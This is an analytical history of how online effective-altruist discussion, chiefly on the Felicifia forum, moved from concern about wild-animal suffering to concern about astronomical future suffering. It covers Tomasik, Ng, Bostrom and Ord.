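The dated threads suggest that Felicifia was better at spreading and testing ideas about suffering than at inventing them. In *Lobby group for wild animal suffering?* (March 2010), spindoctor wrote that a couple of pages by "Alan Dawrst" had been enough to show that wild animal suffering was a key ethical question, and guessed that fewer than 100 people were committed to the cause. Tomasik had first published on the subject on his own site in 2007. He recounts in *How I Started Writing about Wild-Animal Suffering* that his contact with Horta began with an email about a different essay in early 2008, before the new forum existed.

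In *feasability of the abolition of wild animal suffering?*, a Felicifia thread from the summer of 2011, Ruairi (2011) asked whether Pearce's plan to give predators contraceptives could work. Tomasik answered that current technology could help only large animals, while nearly all the suffering was among small ones. He thought it was perhaps more important to make people think twice before multiplying wild suffering through terraforming (making other planets habitable), directed panspermia (deliberately seeding them with life), sentient simulations or lab universes. He posted this on 19 July, five months before the thread of scenarios that grew into *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering*.

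Other members used the same far-future reasoning to argue against him. Arepo argued that wild species are a source of scientific discoveries, that discoveries build on one another, and that even a small chance of a vast, happy future population could make preserving nature worthwhile, however unpleasant it was. In October a member called LadyMorgana extended this argument, suggesting that if humanity should survive to learn more about whether life is worth having, perhaps it should also terraform planets and create lab universes, since the knowledge gained might outweigh the suffering. LadyMorgana distrusted this conclusion, because by the same argument someone 99 percent sure that suffering vastly outweighs happiness should keep waiting for more evidence. A simpler objection to creating lab universes is that no information comes back from them, so they would teach us nothing beyond what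 the experimenters learned from the attempt.

The forum's clearest claim to originality is that December 2011 thread. Tomasik had already discussed several of the dangers it lists, but he first listed them together there.

### The move to Facebook

By then many members were leaving. Anthis dates the move to social media to 2011 and 2012. An "Effective Altruists" Facebook group, created in November 2012, eventually became the main meeting place. When Carey announced in October 2012 that he was stepping down, Tomasik argued for keeping Felicifia because search engines couldn't find Facebook discussions and some of the groups were private. Arepo thought posting on the forum was much more valuable, though posting on Facebook was much easier. Hurford added that people on Facebook seemed less committed to animals and to giving money away.

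Hurford took over as administrator in November, during what Arepo called a siege by spambots (Carey, 2012, *New Administrator*, and replies). In October 2014 Hurford announced that the forum would accept no new members, and it went offline in 2018. Tomasik had seen early on that its contents could be lost. In *Felicifia backups* (Tomasik, 2012), he noted that the Internet Archive had saved the site only six times in 2011, and he kept reminding Carey until Carey made a full copy in April 2012. Louis Francini published a complete archive of the new forum in May 2020, but only part of Baum's original site survives.

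According to Anthis, much of what members wrote to each other by email and on Facebook is lost. An idea whose earliest surviving record is a Felicifia thread may therefore have started in one of those lost messages.

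## How did concern for wild animals become concern about the future?

Tomasik published his main essay on animals, *The Importance of Wild-Animal Suffering*, in July 2009, about nine months after the new Felicifia opened. He last edited the current web version (Center on Long-Term Risk, 2009) in May 2020. He also prepared a version for the journal *Relations*, which published it in November 2015 (Tomasik, 2015). In both versions, he starts with animals alive today and ends by asking animal advocates to influence what humanity's descendants will do.

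### How many animals there are, and how they live

An early version survives in Spanish as the Center on Long-Term Risk's *La importancia del sufrimiento de los animales salvajes*. It includes a table of Tomasik's population estimates, with question marks he added himself.

| Kind of animal | Estimated number alive |
|---|---|
| Laboratory animals | 10^8 |
| Humans | 7 × 10^9 |
| Livestock | 2.4 × 10^10 |
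| Land birds | 10^10 (?) |
| Land mammals | 10^11 (?) |
| Land reptiles | 10^11 to 10^12 (?) |
| Amphibians | 10^11 to 10^12 (?) |
| Insects | 10^18 to 10^19 |

He gave no figure for fish and thought zooplankton (tiny drifting sea animals) were about as numerous as insects. Even without fish, wild vertebrates would outnumber livestock by between 13 and 90 to one. With insects included, there are at least 140 million wild animals for every human.

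Many of these animals die badly. A lioness can't easily reach a zebra's main blood vessels through its thick neck, so she suffocates it, which takes five or six minutes. Birds caught in an ice storm may freeze to their branches. Fear can also do lasting harm. In one line of research, mice exposed to a predator still did worse on a memory test about four weeks later.

Tomasik grants that natural selection should limit misery during an animal's useful life, because a traumatised animal finds less food and raises fewer young. But he thinks selection doesn't limit the pain of dying, because once death is certain, how it feels makes no difference to how many offspring the animal leaves.

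### Ten thousand eggs, two survivors

Tomasik's case that suffering outweighs happiness in nature rests mainly on the fact that most animals die young. In a stable population, each parent leaves on average one offspring that survives to breed, however many it produces. Ng (1995), in *Towards Welfare Biology*, reproduced a table of typical egg numbers: 4 to 6 for a starling, 6,000 to 20,000 for a bullfrog and about 2 million for a scallop.

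If a bullfrog breeds once and lays 10,000 eggs, on average two become breeding adults, replacing her and her mate, and the other 9,998 die before they can breed. Suppose half the eggs become tadpoles that can feel pain, an adult's whole life contains a net 100 units of happiness, and each tadpole's early death contains 1 unit of suffering. The two adults contribute +200 and the 4,998 tadpoles that die early contribute −4,998, for a total of −4,798. To break even, an adult's life would have to be about 2,500 times as good as an early death is bad.

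If only 100 of the 10,000 live long enough to feel anything, then only 98 early deaths matter and the total is +102. So the answer depends heavily on the age at which young animals become sentient. General doubt about whether frogs can feel anything doesn't change the sign of the total, because it shrinks the happiness and the suffering in the same proportion.

For evidence about the age at which young animals may become conscious, Tomasik relies mostly on a 2005 report by the European Food Safety Authority. Chicks make coordinated movements three or four days before they hatch. The report's test for fish and amphibians is whether they can feed independently, and striped bass start hunting zooplankton within days of hatching. Other researchers found that skink eggs disturbed by a simulated predator hatched within seconds and that the young lizards sprinted away. These behaviors are signs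 of a working nervous system but don't prove feeling. The European report also notes that most fish and amphibian larvae are poorly developed when they hatch, and these animals have the largest broods. On the web, Tomasik concludes that a "significant" fraction of the young may be conscious when they die. In the journal he wrote "nontrivial", and the evidence doesn't support a stronger word.

For insects he relies on expected value, as in the 2008 interview, but adds that the intensity of an animal's feelings may depend on its brain size. This can matter more than the probability of sentience. Suppose there are 10^18 insects, and use his earlier probability of sentience, 0.2. If an insect's suffering counts for a ten-thousandth of a human's, the expected total is equivalent to 2 × 10^13 humans, about 3,000 times the human population. If it counts for a hundred-millionth, the equivalent is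 2 billion humans, less than the human population. The conclusion can hold even with a large discount, but nobody knows how large the discount should be.

### Ng's proof and the mistake in it

In a 1995 paper, Yew-Kwang Ng, an economist at Monash University, proposed a science of "welfare biology" to study which species can feel, whether their lives are good or bad, and how to improve them. In the Reducing Suffering interview *Yew-Kwang Ng on Wild-Animal Suffering*, he rated the paper as more important for reducing suffering than all his work in economics.

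Ng gave an informal argument close to Tomasik's. He thought an animal that starves or is killed by a predator before it can mate probably has a bad life overall. He also used a numerical example to show how natural selection can favour misery. Suppose each survivor's life is worth +2 and each early death is worth −1. If an adult has ten young and three survive, the total is 6 − 7 = −1. If it has five young and two survive, the total is 4 − 3 = +1. The first population grows faster, so its total suffering increases.

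He then tried to derive the same conclusion from the economics of evolution. Pleasure and pain work as incentives, but a nervous system uses energy to produce them. Let *E* be the enjoyment of an animal that succeeds in breeding, *S* the suffering of one that fails, and *n* the number of failures for each success. The incentive is strongest when the gap between success and failure, *E* + *S*, is as large as possible. But resources are limited, so the cost of one animal's enjoyment plus the cost of *n* animals' suffering has to stay within a fixed budget:

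*C*ₑ + *nC*ₛ = constant

The best use of the available resources satisfies *nE*′(*C*ₑ) = *S*′(*C*ₛ). This means that a few more resources devoted to one animal's suffering must add *n* times as much feeling as the same amount devoted to enjoyment, because *n* animals each use the extra resources. Ng assumed that pleasure and pain take the same resources to produce and that both have diminishing returns, so each extra unit of feeling takes more resources than the last. Where failure is common, each animal that fails therefore suffers less. Ng called this a kind of "God-made fairness" between species. He still thought that the animals that fail would together suffer more than the one that succeeds would enjoy, so that *nS* > *E*, and he named this result the Buddhist Premise.

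The last step was wrong because diminishing returns alone don't guarantee its conclusion, as Groff and Ng (2019) showed in *Does suffering dominate enjoyment in the animal kingdom*. The table below applies Ng's condition to three ways feeling might depend on cost, all with diminishing returns. In each case, there are ten failures for every success, and the successful animal's enjoyment is 1.

| Feeling produced at cost *C* | Suffering of each failure | Suffering of all ten |
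|---|---|---|
| *C*^(1/4) | 0.46 | 4.6 |
| *C*^(1/2) | 0.1 | 1 |
| *C*^(3/4) | 0.001 | 0.01 |

The last row shows Groff and Ng's counterexample, in which enjoyment is a hundred times greater than suffering. In the corrected version, suffering is sure to exceed enjoyment if the square of the function also has diminishing returns, but nobody knows whether it does. Groff and Ng also tried a logarithmic function, because human perception of stimuli such as length is roughly logarithmic. The result then depended on the resources an animal's body can devote to producing feelings, and greater resources favoured suffering. If small animals have fewer of these resources, this goes against Tomasik's view that they are the worst off, though Groff and Ng warn that the resources may not increase with body size.

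The mistake had spread widely. Groff (2019) noted in *How much do wild animals suffer* that writers on the subject often cite several sources that all cite Ng. In the 2015 journal article, Tomasik quoted Ng's conclusion to support his own. The web version now has a note about the error.

The argument from early deaths never depended on the proof, so losing the proof doesn't refute it. But Ng's model challenges an assumption behind that argument, because it implies that when deaths are numerous, each may involve less suffering. Tomasik would have to reply that natural selection hasn't closely tuned the pain of dying as an incentive, and there is no good evidence either way. Groff and Ng recommend agnosticism. The debate continues in later posts that link to *How much do wild animals suffer*, including "Most Animals Have Bad Lives" (August 2025) and "Don't overupdate on evolutionary cost-balancing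 arguments" (February 2026).

### Can humans judge these lives, or improve them?

Tomasik accepts that people can overestimate wild animals' suffering by imagining themselves in the animals' place. Someone who pictures a winter night outdoors in a sweatshirt, for example, forgets that a fox has fur. He also accepts that constant stress would put an animal at a disadvantage, which gives evolution a reason not to favor it, and that a short-lived animal might feel a given injury less because it has less future to protect. But he thinks people are at least as likely to underestimate the suffering. His readers are mostly warm, fed and safe, and they picture nature as songbirds and gazelles, although the typical wild animal is more like an ant or a tiny fish.

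He also considers why animals don't kill themselves if their lives are so bad. He replies that most probably don't understand death, and that they have no painless way to kill themselves. Natural selection would also favour a will to live that persists even in misery. Hens in battery cages don't generally kill themselves either, and few animal advocates conclude that those hens are happy. These are good replies, but they only remove a piece of evidence for happy lives, because animals that would cling to life however they felt could be either happy or miserable.

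*The Unproven (And Unprovable) Case For Net Wild Animal Suffering* accepts that wild animals suffer but denies that anyone can show whether their lives are good or bad on balance. Its main objection is that Tomasik underestimated how hard it is to compare happiness between individuals and between species. The bullfrog example shows why this matters, since the numbers for a good adult life and a bad early death were invented. Tomasik wrote a reply, and in his own essay he says that many wild animals have dreadful experiences whatever the overall balance. That is true and is enough to justify caring about them, but it doesn't show that fewer wild animals would be better, which some of his practical suggestions require.

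People also worry that acting on those suggestions would increase animal suffering. The philosopher Peter Singer wrote in 1973 that interfering with wildlife probably would, and that humans should leave it alone. Tomasik answers that past interference wasn't meant to help animals, so its record is a poor guide. Besides, humans already interfere by farming, building and changing the climate, and could at least ask how these activities affect animals. Matthew Clarke and Ng asked that question about a cull of starving kangaroos at an Australian army base. Tomasik also suggests that if farmers are going to use insecticides anyway, chemists might look for ones that kill faster or less painfully.

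He distinguishes helping animals from protecting nature. If most wild lives are bad, paving over a habitat may prevent more suffering than it causes. He tells advocates to act on this cautiously, because many people value wilderness and would turn against the cause. Given their uncertainty, Groff and Ng instead suggest that people who care about wild animals fund research and meanwhile support ordinary conservation, whose benefits to humans are better known.

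Delon and Purves later made a more sweeping objection than Singer's in *Wild Animal Suffering is Intractable* (2018). They accepted that suffering is a reason to act, but argued that ecosystems are so complex that we have no reason to expect large interventions to reduce it. They examined two gene-editing proposals and asked for models that could predict the effects on both ecosystems and animals' well-being. Ng had also been cautious, opposing intervention in the near future but hoping that science would eventually make it safe.

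### Why spread concern instead?

Tomasik largely agrees that quick fixes are dangerous, but he differs from most writers on the subject in what he recommends instead. In the web version's opening summary, he calls present suffering in nature tragic but says it "pales by comparison" with the good or harm that technologically advanced descendants could do. They might take wildlife to other planets or simulate it in detail without thinking about the animals. His "#1 priority" is therefore to ensure that future intelligence prevents wild-animal suffering rather than multiplying it, and he asks activists to spread concern for wild animals among people likely to be sympathetic.

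The advice makes sense only if one considers effects over a long period. Suppose that a humane insecticide could spare 10^12 insects a painful death every year for a century, or 10^14 in all. Suppose also that space settlement would eventually create 10^24 suffering insects, and that a campaign today could reduce the chance of this by one in a billion. The campaign would prevent 10^15 cases of suffering in expectation, ten times as many as the insecticide. Someone who looked only a century ahead would choose the insecticide, or perhaps turn to farm animals, where it is much clearer what would help.

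Spreading concern also has an advantage that doesn't depend on this comparison. Humans can't yet safely help most wild animals, so for now money and effort can do more by preparing people who might act later. Even if future humans can repair ecosystems, they will do so only if they care about the animals there. The same concern would make them hesitate before creating new ecosystems, so an advocate needn't predict whether technology will mostly help or harm. Tomasik hoped, as Pearce did, that space probes might one day relieve the suffering of animals on other planets.

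The one-in-a-billion figure is the weak point, because Tomasik gives no estimate of how far a campaign today could affect decisions centuries away, and it is hard to see how anyone could measure it. The objection Delon and Purves raise about ecosystems applies here too, because societies are also complicated and ideas can have unintended effects. Tomasik himself saw a danger that advocates who teach people to care about wild animals might end up strengthening support for wilderness and for leaving nature alone, which on his view would make things worse.

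Some evidence suggests that the idea could attract people. In 2010 spindoctor guessed that fewer than 100 people were committed to the cause. By 30 August 2015, Tomasik reported, a Facebook group on reducing wild-animal suffering had 1,370 members. The concern had spread quickly for such an unpopular cause, though joining a group is much less than influencing a civilization.

It is also unclear whether concern for wildlife is the right concern to spread. In a 2019 comment on *A vision for anthropocentrism to supplant wild animal suffering*, Tomasik largely agreed with Anthis that farm animals are a closer model for most far-future suffering than wild animals are. Farm animals suffer because someone finds them useful, and many future minds might suffer for the same reason. Tomasik still wanted some advocates to work on natural suffering, partly because large simulations might reproduce it.

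### When did the future enter the essay?

Four versions of Tomasik's case help answer this question. One is a short pamphlet from about 2010 on the website Reducing Suffering, which refers readers to the 2009 essay for more.

| Version | What the opening or main text has on the future | Intended audience for the message |
|---|---|---|
| Early essay, in Spanish translation | Present suffering pales beside what descendants could do, and influencing them is the main priority | Activists, academics and the general public |
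| Pamphlet, about 2010 | A passing mention of spreading life into space, and a hope that far-future people can help animals | Friends and acquaintances |
| Journal article, November 2015 | One sentence at the end of the abstract, asking that descendants think twice before spreading ecosystems | Activists, academics and other sympathetic groups |
| Web version, last edited May 2020 | The same priority as in the early essay | Activists, academics and other sympathetic groups |

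Tomasik probably emphasized the future from the beginning or soon after. The pamphlet, the journal article and the current website alone might suggest that he added this emphasis after 2015, but the Spanish translation makes that very unlikely. Although undated, it credits its population table to "Alan Dawrst" and cites nothing published after 2009, and its opening already ranks the future above the present. Tomasik played down the emphasis for readers who might find it strange, and in the journal article he left the details to the last few pages.

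The early essay warns about lab universes, and the current one replaces this with a warning about sentient simulations. The early essay also lists progress in artificial intelligence among the things that might help wild animals, but by 2015 Tomasik was warning that faster progress could cause other kinds of suffering.

He also became more careful about outreach. Talking about wild animals might put off people who would otherwise have stopped eating meat, since critics of vegetarianism often use nature's cruelty to make concern for animals look absurd. In the early essay, he thought this risk was worth taking, because setting back the animal movement would be no great loss by comparison if it never looked beyond farms, laboratories and pets. In the later versions, he recommends starting with receptive groups such as philosophers, transhumanists and scientists. He also suggests that a warning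 against taking wild-animal suffering into space might suit a wide audience, because people wouldn't have to change their daily lives.

### Horta and McMahan

Academic philosophers were taking up wild-animal suffering at about the same time. Oscar Horta, who had corresponded with Tomasik since 2008, published several articles on it in 2010. One of them cited Tomasik's essay, according to *The Importance of Wild-Animal Suffering* on Kris Yotam's wiki. Horta used the argument from early deaths to attack the idea that nature is idyllic, and called for humans to intervene where they could. Horta (2015) goes further in *The Problem of Evil in Nature*, describing the excess of suffering over happiness as an unavoidable result of evolution when resources are scarce.

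Jeff McMahan, a well-known moral philosopher who writes on killing, reached far more readers with "The Meat Eaters", which *The New York Times* published in September 2010. Groff and Ng summarise him as arguing that people of good will should hope for predatory species to die out gradually. Tomasik was less enthusiastic about this as a practical aim. In the early essay he conceded that advocates probably shouldn't spend their resources on removing predators from healthy ecosystems. Most of the animals he worried about were also so small that losing large predators such as lions would make little difference to them.

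Like Tomasik, Horta and McMahan thought humans should care about natural suffering, but their arguments show little sign that they shared his concern with the far future. Both asked what humans should want for animals on Earth. Their conclusions would be just as strong if nobody ever left the planet, while the case for Tomasik's choice of priority would be weaker.

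## What happens to the astronomical waste argument when suffering is counted?

Tomasik prioritized the far future because of how many beings it might contain. Bostrom had already drawn very different advice from the same fact. In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) estimated how many people could live in space and concluded that utilitarians should devote all their efforts to making sure humanity eventually gets there. A pessimist can accept nearly all of his arithmetic but dispute an assumption that he defended in a few sentences.

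### Bostrom's arithmetic

Stars are burning fuel, and nobody is using the energy. To estimate how many lives that energy could support, Bostrom assumed that the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, contains 10^13 stars. A planet-sized computer powered by one star might perform 10^42 operations per second, and a human brain performs perhaps 10^17. The supercluster could therefore run 10^13 × 10^42 ÷ 10^17 = 10^38 simulated people at once. If each lives for about a century, every century of delay in using the energy means 10^38 fewer lives, or roughly 10^29 per second.

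For readers who doubt that a computer can run a person, Bostrom assumed 10^10 biological humans around each star, which still gives a loss of more than 10^13 lives per second. He set aside Milan Cirkovic's much larger estimate of 10^46 lives per century because Cirkovic assumed that people could use all the wasted energy, and no known technology comes close to that.

Bostrom argued that safety matters far more than speed, though these numbers seem to favor developing technology as fast as possible. Let *T* be the number of years the resources will last, and suppose they produce value at a steady rate. A delay of *d* years then loses a fraction *d*/*T* of the total, while raising the probability of colonization by Δ*p* gains a fraction Δ*p*. The two are equal when *d* = Δ*p* × *T* (for someone who was otherwise sure that colonization would happen). Galaxies last for billions of years, so with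 *T* at one billion, one percentage point is worth a delay of 10 million years. Nobody today can change the date of colonization by more than decades. Bostrom therefore advised utilitarians to "Minimize existential risk!" Later writers mostly followed this emphasis, and EA Forum's *Astronomical waste* notes that they tend to use the phrase for the loss from extinction rather than from delay.

The argument works for any view, utilitarian or not, on which value adds up across people and doesn't shrink because it lies in the future. It also assumes that the future lives would be good. Bostrom called this a weak assumption, since most people think present human lives are worthwhile and a civilization able to colonize the supercluster could probably provide at least minimally good conditions. But a civilization that could provide such conditions might not do so. Both of his reasons also concern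 humans, while the pessimists worried mostly about animals and computer programs.

A year earlier, Bostrom (2002) had acknowledged the assumption more openly in *Existential Risks*. He mentioned the Greek myth in which Silenus tells King Midas that people would be better off not existing, and granted that if Silenus were right, a collective decision to stop reproducing would not be an existential disaster.

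### Putting suffering into the sum

Bostrom's calculation applies equally to suffering. If one in a million of the biological lives he counts were wretched, a colonized supercluster would produce more than 10 million wretched lives every second. His comparison of speed and safety also applies. For someone who expects a bad future, reducing its probability by one percentage point is worth more than any delay people could realistically achieve.

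Östman (2012), in the Felicifia thread *Astronomically astronomical waste*, noted in passing that a negative utilitarian could apply his reasoning to suffering. His main aim was to show that Bostrom's figures were far too low, because a utilitarian should also count unlikely futures that would be much larger. If probes could travel through wormholes and multiply tenfold every ten years for 10 billion years, the total would grow by a billion orders of magnitude, and he couldn't justify giving this a probability below 1 in 10,000.

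Pablo Stafforini drew a better lesson in the replies to Östman. People who know that the stakes are astronomical, but not whether the future will be good or bad, should first try to find out which. This is sensible advice for anyone whose view could change, though it assumes that research can answer the question in time.

The earlier formula, *H* − *kS*, shows what they would need to find out. Happiness minus suffering times the exchange rate is negative when *kS* > *H*, which means:

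*k* > *H*/*S*

If a civilization grows a trillionfold and the mix of happiness and suffering stays the same, *H* and *S* both grow a trillionfold. So the number of stars affects how much is at stake but not whether the total is positive.

Here *H* and *S* must be expected amounts, and their ratio can be much closer to even than the ratio in any possible future. Suppose two outcomes are equally likely, one with 1,000 units of happiness and 1 of suffering, and the other with 1 of happiness and 1,000 of suffering. The expected amount of each is 500.5. Tomasik thought the expected amounts of happiness and suffering were probably within a few orders of magnitude of each other, but that the actual amounts might not be.

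There are three ways to reach a negative total. For a negative utilitarian, any future with suffering in it has negative value, and only a different ethical view could change that. A negative-leaning utilitarian gets a negative total by setting *k* above *H*/*S*, so the result depends on both ethics and forecasting. A classical utilitarian, who sets *k* at 1, gets one only by expecting more suffering than happiness. A forum member called Hedonic Treader was roughly in this third position, weighting the two equally but unsure whether future nonhuman life would feel more good than bad. Tomasik's prediction about colonization isn't enough to give a classical utilitarian a negative total, because it leaves out happiness.

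Views about creating people can lead to a similar result. Bostrom discussed "person-affecting" utilitarians, who care about people who exist or will exist anyway and see no loss when possible people are never born. For them, extinction is bad because it cuts short existing lives, by about 40 years each for the six billion people then alive. As Bostrom described it, this view gives no general reason to care which future people come into existence, so it wouldn't count creating miserable people as bad. But someone who thinks creating a miserable life is wrong and creating a happy one is neutral would count only the misery in Bostrom's 10^29 lives per second. That person could still care a lot about making existing people happier.

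### One minute at the stake

In December 2012, Tomasik wrote in a reply to Shulman on Felicifia that it would take thousands of years of happy life to make him agree to one minute of burning at the stake. Even a thousand years is about 526 million minutes, which implies an exchange rate of about 500 million to one.

If happiness exceeds suffering by three orders of magnitude, *H*/*S* is 1,000, and a *k* of 500 million makes the future overwhelmingly bad. Happiness would have to be 500,000 times greater for the future to break even. The million-to-one forecast that Althaus and Gloor attributed to some effective altruists would still fall short by a factor of 500.

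This calculation wrongly applies a rate for burning to all suffering. It also compares equal lengths of time, while *k* is supposed to compare equal amounts of happiness and suffering. A minute of burning contains far more suffering than a minute of ordinary contentment contains happiness, and even a classical utilitarian would want compensation for that difference. If burning is 10,000 times as intense, intensity accounts for a factor of 10,000 in Tomasik's 500 million, and the extra moral weight is only 50,000. If it is 500 million times as intense, a classical utilitarian could refuse the same bargain, so horror at burning doesn't by itself show which theory a person holds.

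Most suffering is also much milder than burning. Consider a future with 10^12 minutes of happiness and 10^10 minutes of suffering. Suppose it takes two happy minutes to outweigh a minute of mild suffering, and 500 million to outweigh a minute as bad as burning.

| Share of suffering as bad as burning | Happy minutes needed to outweigh it all | Value of the future |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 × 10^10 | +9.8 × 10^11 |
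| One minute in 100 million | 7 × 10^10 | +9.3 × 10^11 |
| One minute in a million | 5 × 10^12 | −4 × 10^12 |
| All | 5 × 10^18 | −5 × 10^18 |

The value turns negative when about one in every five million minutes of suffering is as bad as burning. For someone with Tomasik's reactions, the ratio of happiness to suffering therefore matters much less than the amount of extreme suffering. Tomasik thought that extreme suffering in the present world was not astronomically rarer than mild suffering. If the same is true of the future, his conclusion still holds by a wide margin after the correction. But if Pearce's programme removed the worst pains and left only mild ones, the future in the table would be good even at Tomasik's rate.

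The rate isn't very firm. To illustrate the negative-leaning view, Tomasik elsewhere suggested that a minute in a brazen bull, a hollow metal statue for roasting people alive, might take millions of years of happiness to outweigh. That is about a thousand times his figure for the stake. He also felt that nothing could compensate for a day in hell. Yet if 1,000 years of happiness outweigh a minute, and the badness adds up minute by minute, as he assumed, then a finite 1.44 million years would outweigh a day. He recognised the obvious reply, that people's feelings barely respond to differences between very large numbers. His figure is therefore good evidence that he would require an enormous amount of happiness, but it is a poor guide to how much.

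### Ord's objections

In February 2013, Toby Ord wrote *Why I'm Not a Negative Utilitarian* to dissuade some of his friends in effective altruism who held views like Tomasik's. He called the theory a "non-starter" and said that, to the best of his knowledge, no mainstream philosopher had ever supported it. Knutsson (2016) replied with several apparent counterexamples, including Gustaf Arrhenius and Krister Bykvist, who had placed themselves in "the negative utilitarian family", and Thomas Metzinger, who had proposed a principle of negative utilitarianism. Ord also made a different argument against each version of the view.

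Ord argued against pure negative utilitarianism by imagining a joyful utopia without suffering that is about to lose almost all its happiness, leaving its people with muzak and potatoes as their only mild pleasures. A pure negative utilitarian would have no reason to prevent this. Center for Reducing Suffering's *Point-by-point critique of Ord's “Why I'm Not a Negative Utilitarian”* objects that words like "threat" and "loss" bring in suffering that the example is meant to exclude. It recommends starting with no world and choosing whether to create blissful people or people who are merely untroubled. This test is fairer and makes indifference look less cruel, but anyone who would still rather create the blissful people, even slightly, thinks happiness counts for something.

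Ord argued against threshold negative utilitarianism with a series of tiny steps from agony down to a pinprick, much like Tomasik's chain of burning temperatures. If no step makes an infinite difference, agony is only finitely worse than a pinprick, and enough happiness can outweigh it. Knutsson replied that the threshold needn't be sharp, just as people can distinguish bald from non-bald heads without believing that a single hair makes the difference.

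Knutsson also suggested that the value of happiness might have a ceiling. If it can never exceed a million units, it can outweigh 500,000 units of suffering but never two million. A world with 100,000 units of happiness and 10,000 of suffering would then be good overall. If colonization multiplied both by 1,000, the happiness would count for only a million units against 10 million of suffering, so growth alone would have made the world bad. Bostrom excluded such views by assuming that one person's happiness doesn't count for less because many others are happy too, although he needed this to hold only for some significant part of what is valuable. A ceiling also has the odd implication that, beyond a certain point, another happy life would add no value.

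Ord's arguments against the negative-leaning view bear most directly on Tomasik's exchange rate. Ord asked what it could mean for a unit of suffering to matter more than a unit of happiness, and could think of only two ways to measure both on one scale. If the units measure moral importance, they are equal by definition and the view becomes classical utilitarianism. If they measure how much an experience affects a person's own well-being, the view can recommend what is worse for everybody. For example, if everyone wanted to accept 5 units of suffering for 10 units of happiness, the trade would make them all better off, but anyone with an exchange rate above 2 would have to call it bad.

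The Center for Reducing Suffering points out that classical utilitarians also need a common scale to weigh suffering and happiness equally, and proposes felt intensity. Knutsson used a similar idea to answer the objection that everyone would be worse off. If suffering does more harm to a person's well-being than equally intense happiness does good, then a trade that looks favourable in units of intensity may be bad for the person who makes it. This makes the view consistent, but it also implies that people who are happy with such trades are wrong about their own lives. Knutsson thought this less awkward than it sounds, because ordinary examples are rarely pure trades of suffering for happiness. Exercise, for instance, may be unpleasant, but it prevents illness. In an example closer to a pure trade, someone agrees to be made ill in a medical trial and spends the fee on champagne instead of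 decent sparkling wine, and he found it reasonable to call that imprudent.

Ord's objection is weak while Tomasik applies the rate from his bargain at the stake only to his own life. It is stronger when he uses the rate to judge a future full of other people, some of whom might accept the minute at the stake for a single happy year. Tomasik acknowledged that readers who minded the stake less than he did would be more optimistic, but he gave no rule for combining their rates with his. In his later discussion of how an idealised society might reflect on its values, people could experience extreme suffering under controlled conditions before deciding how bad it is. Even then, he expected some disagreements to remain.

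Ord's objection is also limited to trades that benefit everyone who makes them. In a colonized galaxy, those who burn and those who flourish would often be different individuals, and those who burn would get nothing in return. Choosing an empty galaxy over that one would therefore not be worse for everyone. Karl Popper, whose remarks Ord treats as the main origin of negative utilitarianism, objected especially to outweighing "one man's pain by another man's pleasure". Ord suspected that many such intuitions are really about helping whoever is worst off. To test this, he asked whether people would rather spare a very fortunate person a minor pain or give some happiness to someone whose life is wretched. People who choose the second may care about the worst off rather than suffering as such. Even so, anyone who gives priority to the worst off has reason to worry about a galaxy in which a few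 burn for the benefit of many.

Shulman proposed another way to state exchange rates, which doesn't depend on human reactions to fire. He would ask people how they would trade "hedonium", hardware that produces as much pleasure as possible per unit of energy, against "dolorium", the equivalent for pain. He claimed that the two would be equally efficient, which was one reason to expect a happier future. Knutsson (2017) replied that nobody can compare their efficiency without knowing what a unit of pleasure or pain is, just as nobody could compare "fearons" of fear with "pridons" of pride. He also noted that people might disagree about the trade because their values differ or because they expect different things of the hardware, and that one couldn't tell which from their answers.

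### Improving the future as a way to reduce existential risk

Tomasik's practical answer didn't depend on the exchange rate. In December 2012 he pointed out that existential risk, as Bostrom defined it, covers more than extinction. Bostrom's paper also includes "shrieks", in which an advanced civilization arises but achieves only a very narrow part of what is possible and desirable, and "whimpers", in which such a civilization gradually loses almost everything people value. A galaxy full of suffering could fit either description. Tomasik therefore said that he too wanted to reduce existential risk, "but not by reducing extinction risk". He would do it by reducing the number of suffering animals, simulated minds and subroutines in a future under human control.

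Let *p* be the probability that humanity survives and colonizes space, and count extinction as zero. The expected value is then *p*(*H* − *kS*). Raising *p* is good or bad depending on *k*, while reducing *S* is good for every positive *k*. Work to raise *p* and work to reduce *S* compare as follows when *p* is 0.8 and the galaxy has 1,000 units of happiness and 10 of suffering, as in the earlier example.

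| Change | Gain at an exchange rate of 1 | Gain at an exchange rate of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Survival becomes one percentage point more likely | +9.9 | −90 |
| Suffering falls from 10 units to 9 | +0.8 | +800 |

Both people welcome removing a tenth of the suffering, so they can cooperate on it. But the classical utilitarian gains about twelve times as much from cutting extinction risk by a percentage point. Tomasik argued that improving the future might be the better investment even for classical utilitarians. In this example, that would be true only if removing the suffering were much easier than reducing the risk, and he didn't estimate how hard either would be.

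LessWrong's *Risks of astronomical suffering* agrees with Tomasik that such outcomes count as existential risks on Bostrom's original definition. That holds only if the suffering is great enough to spoil the future as a whole, which depends on how much happiness it takes to offset a given amount of suffering. The Center on Long-Term Risk gives the example of a future with 10^35 happy individuals and 10^25 unhappy ones. Suppose the unhappy ones burned throughout lives as long as everyone else's. If each year of burning cancelled 500 million happy years, the suffering would cancel only 5 percent of the happiness. If each minute of burning cancelled a million happy years, the same future would be a catastrophe.

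## How could space colonization and simulations multiply suffering?

Nothing in the dispute over weighing happiness against suffering explains where the suffering would come from. Robert Wiblin asked for examples, and on 13 December 2011 Tomasik answered on Felicifia with three:

- Humans terraform other planets and take wild animals there, and some people go further and seed life throughout the galaxy.
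- Descendants with enormous computing power run simulations whose inhabitants can feel. Some of these replay human history, including its torture chambers and death camps, and others explore minds that never evolved.
- Advanced AI relies on huge numbers of small learning programs that turn out to suffer, an idea Tomasik credited to Shulman.

He offered the list to get people's imaginations started and didn't claim that these were the likeliest bad futures.

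Tomasik kept all three when he expanded the post into *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering*, and he added "black swans", meaning dangers nobody has thought of yet. He changed the simulations most, and the current text describes simulated evolution and wars instead of death camps. The number of learning programs has grown from "trillions upon trillions" to "decillions" (a decillion is 10^33), though he doesn't calculate either figure. He also dropped a useful guess from 2011 that most sentient organisms never become superintelligent, which would mean that most planets with animals never produce anyone able to help them.

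### Animals on other planets

Terraforming would start with hardy microbes, continue with plants and perhaps end with animals. Martyn Fogg, who reviewed the research on Mars in 2011, thought that introducing animals would probably remain a distant prospect. But Tomasik, discussing Fogg's review in a 2014 essay, notes that settlers would benefit much earlier. A thicker atmosphere would shield them from cosmic rays, make flight easier and reduce their need for pressure suits.

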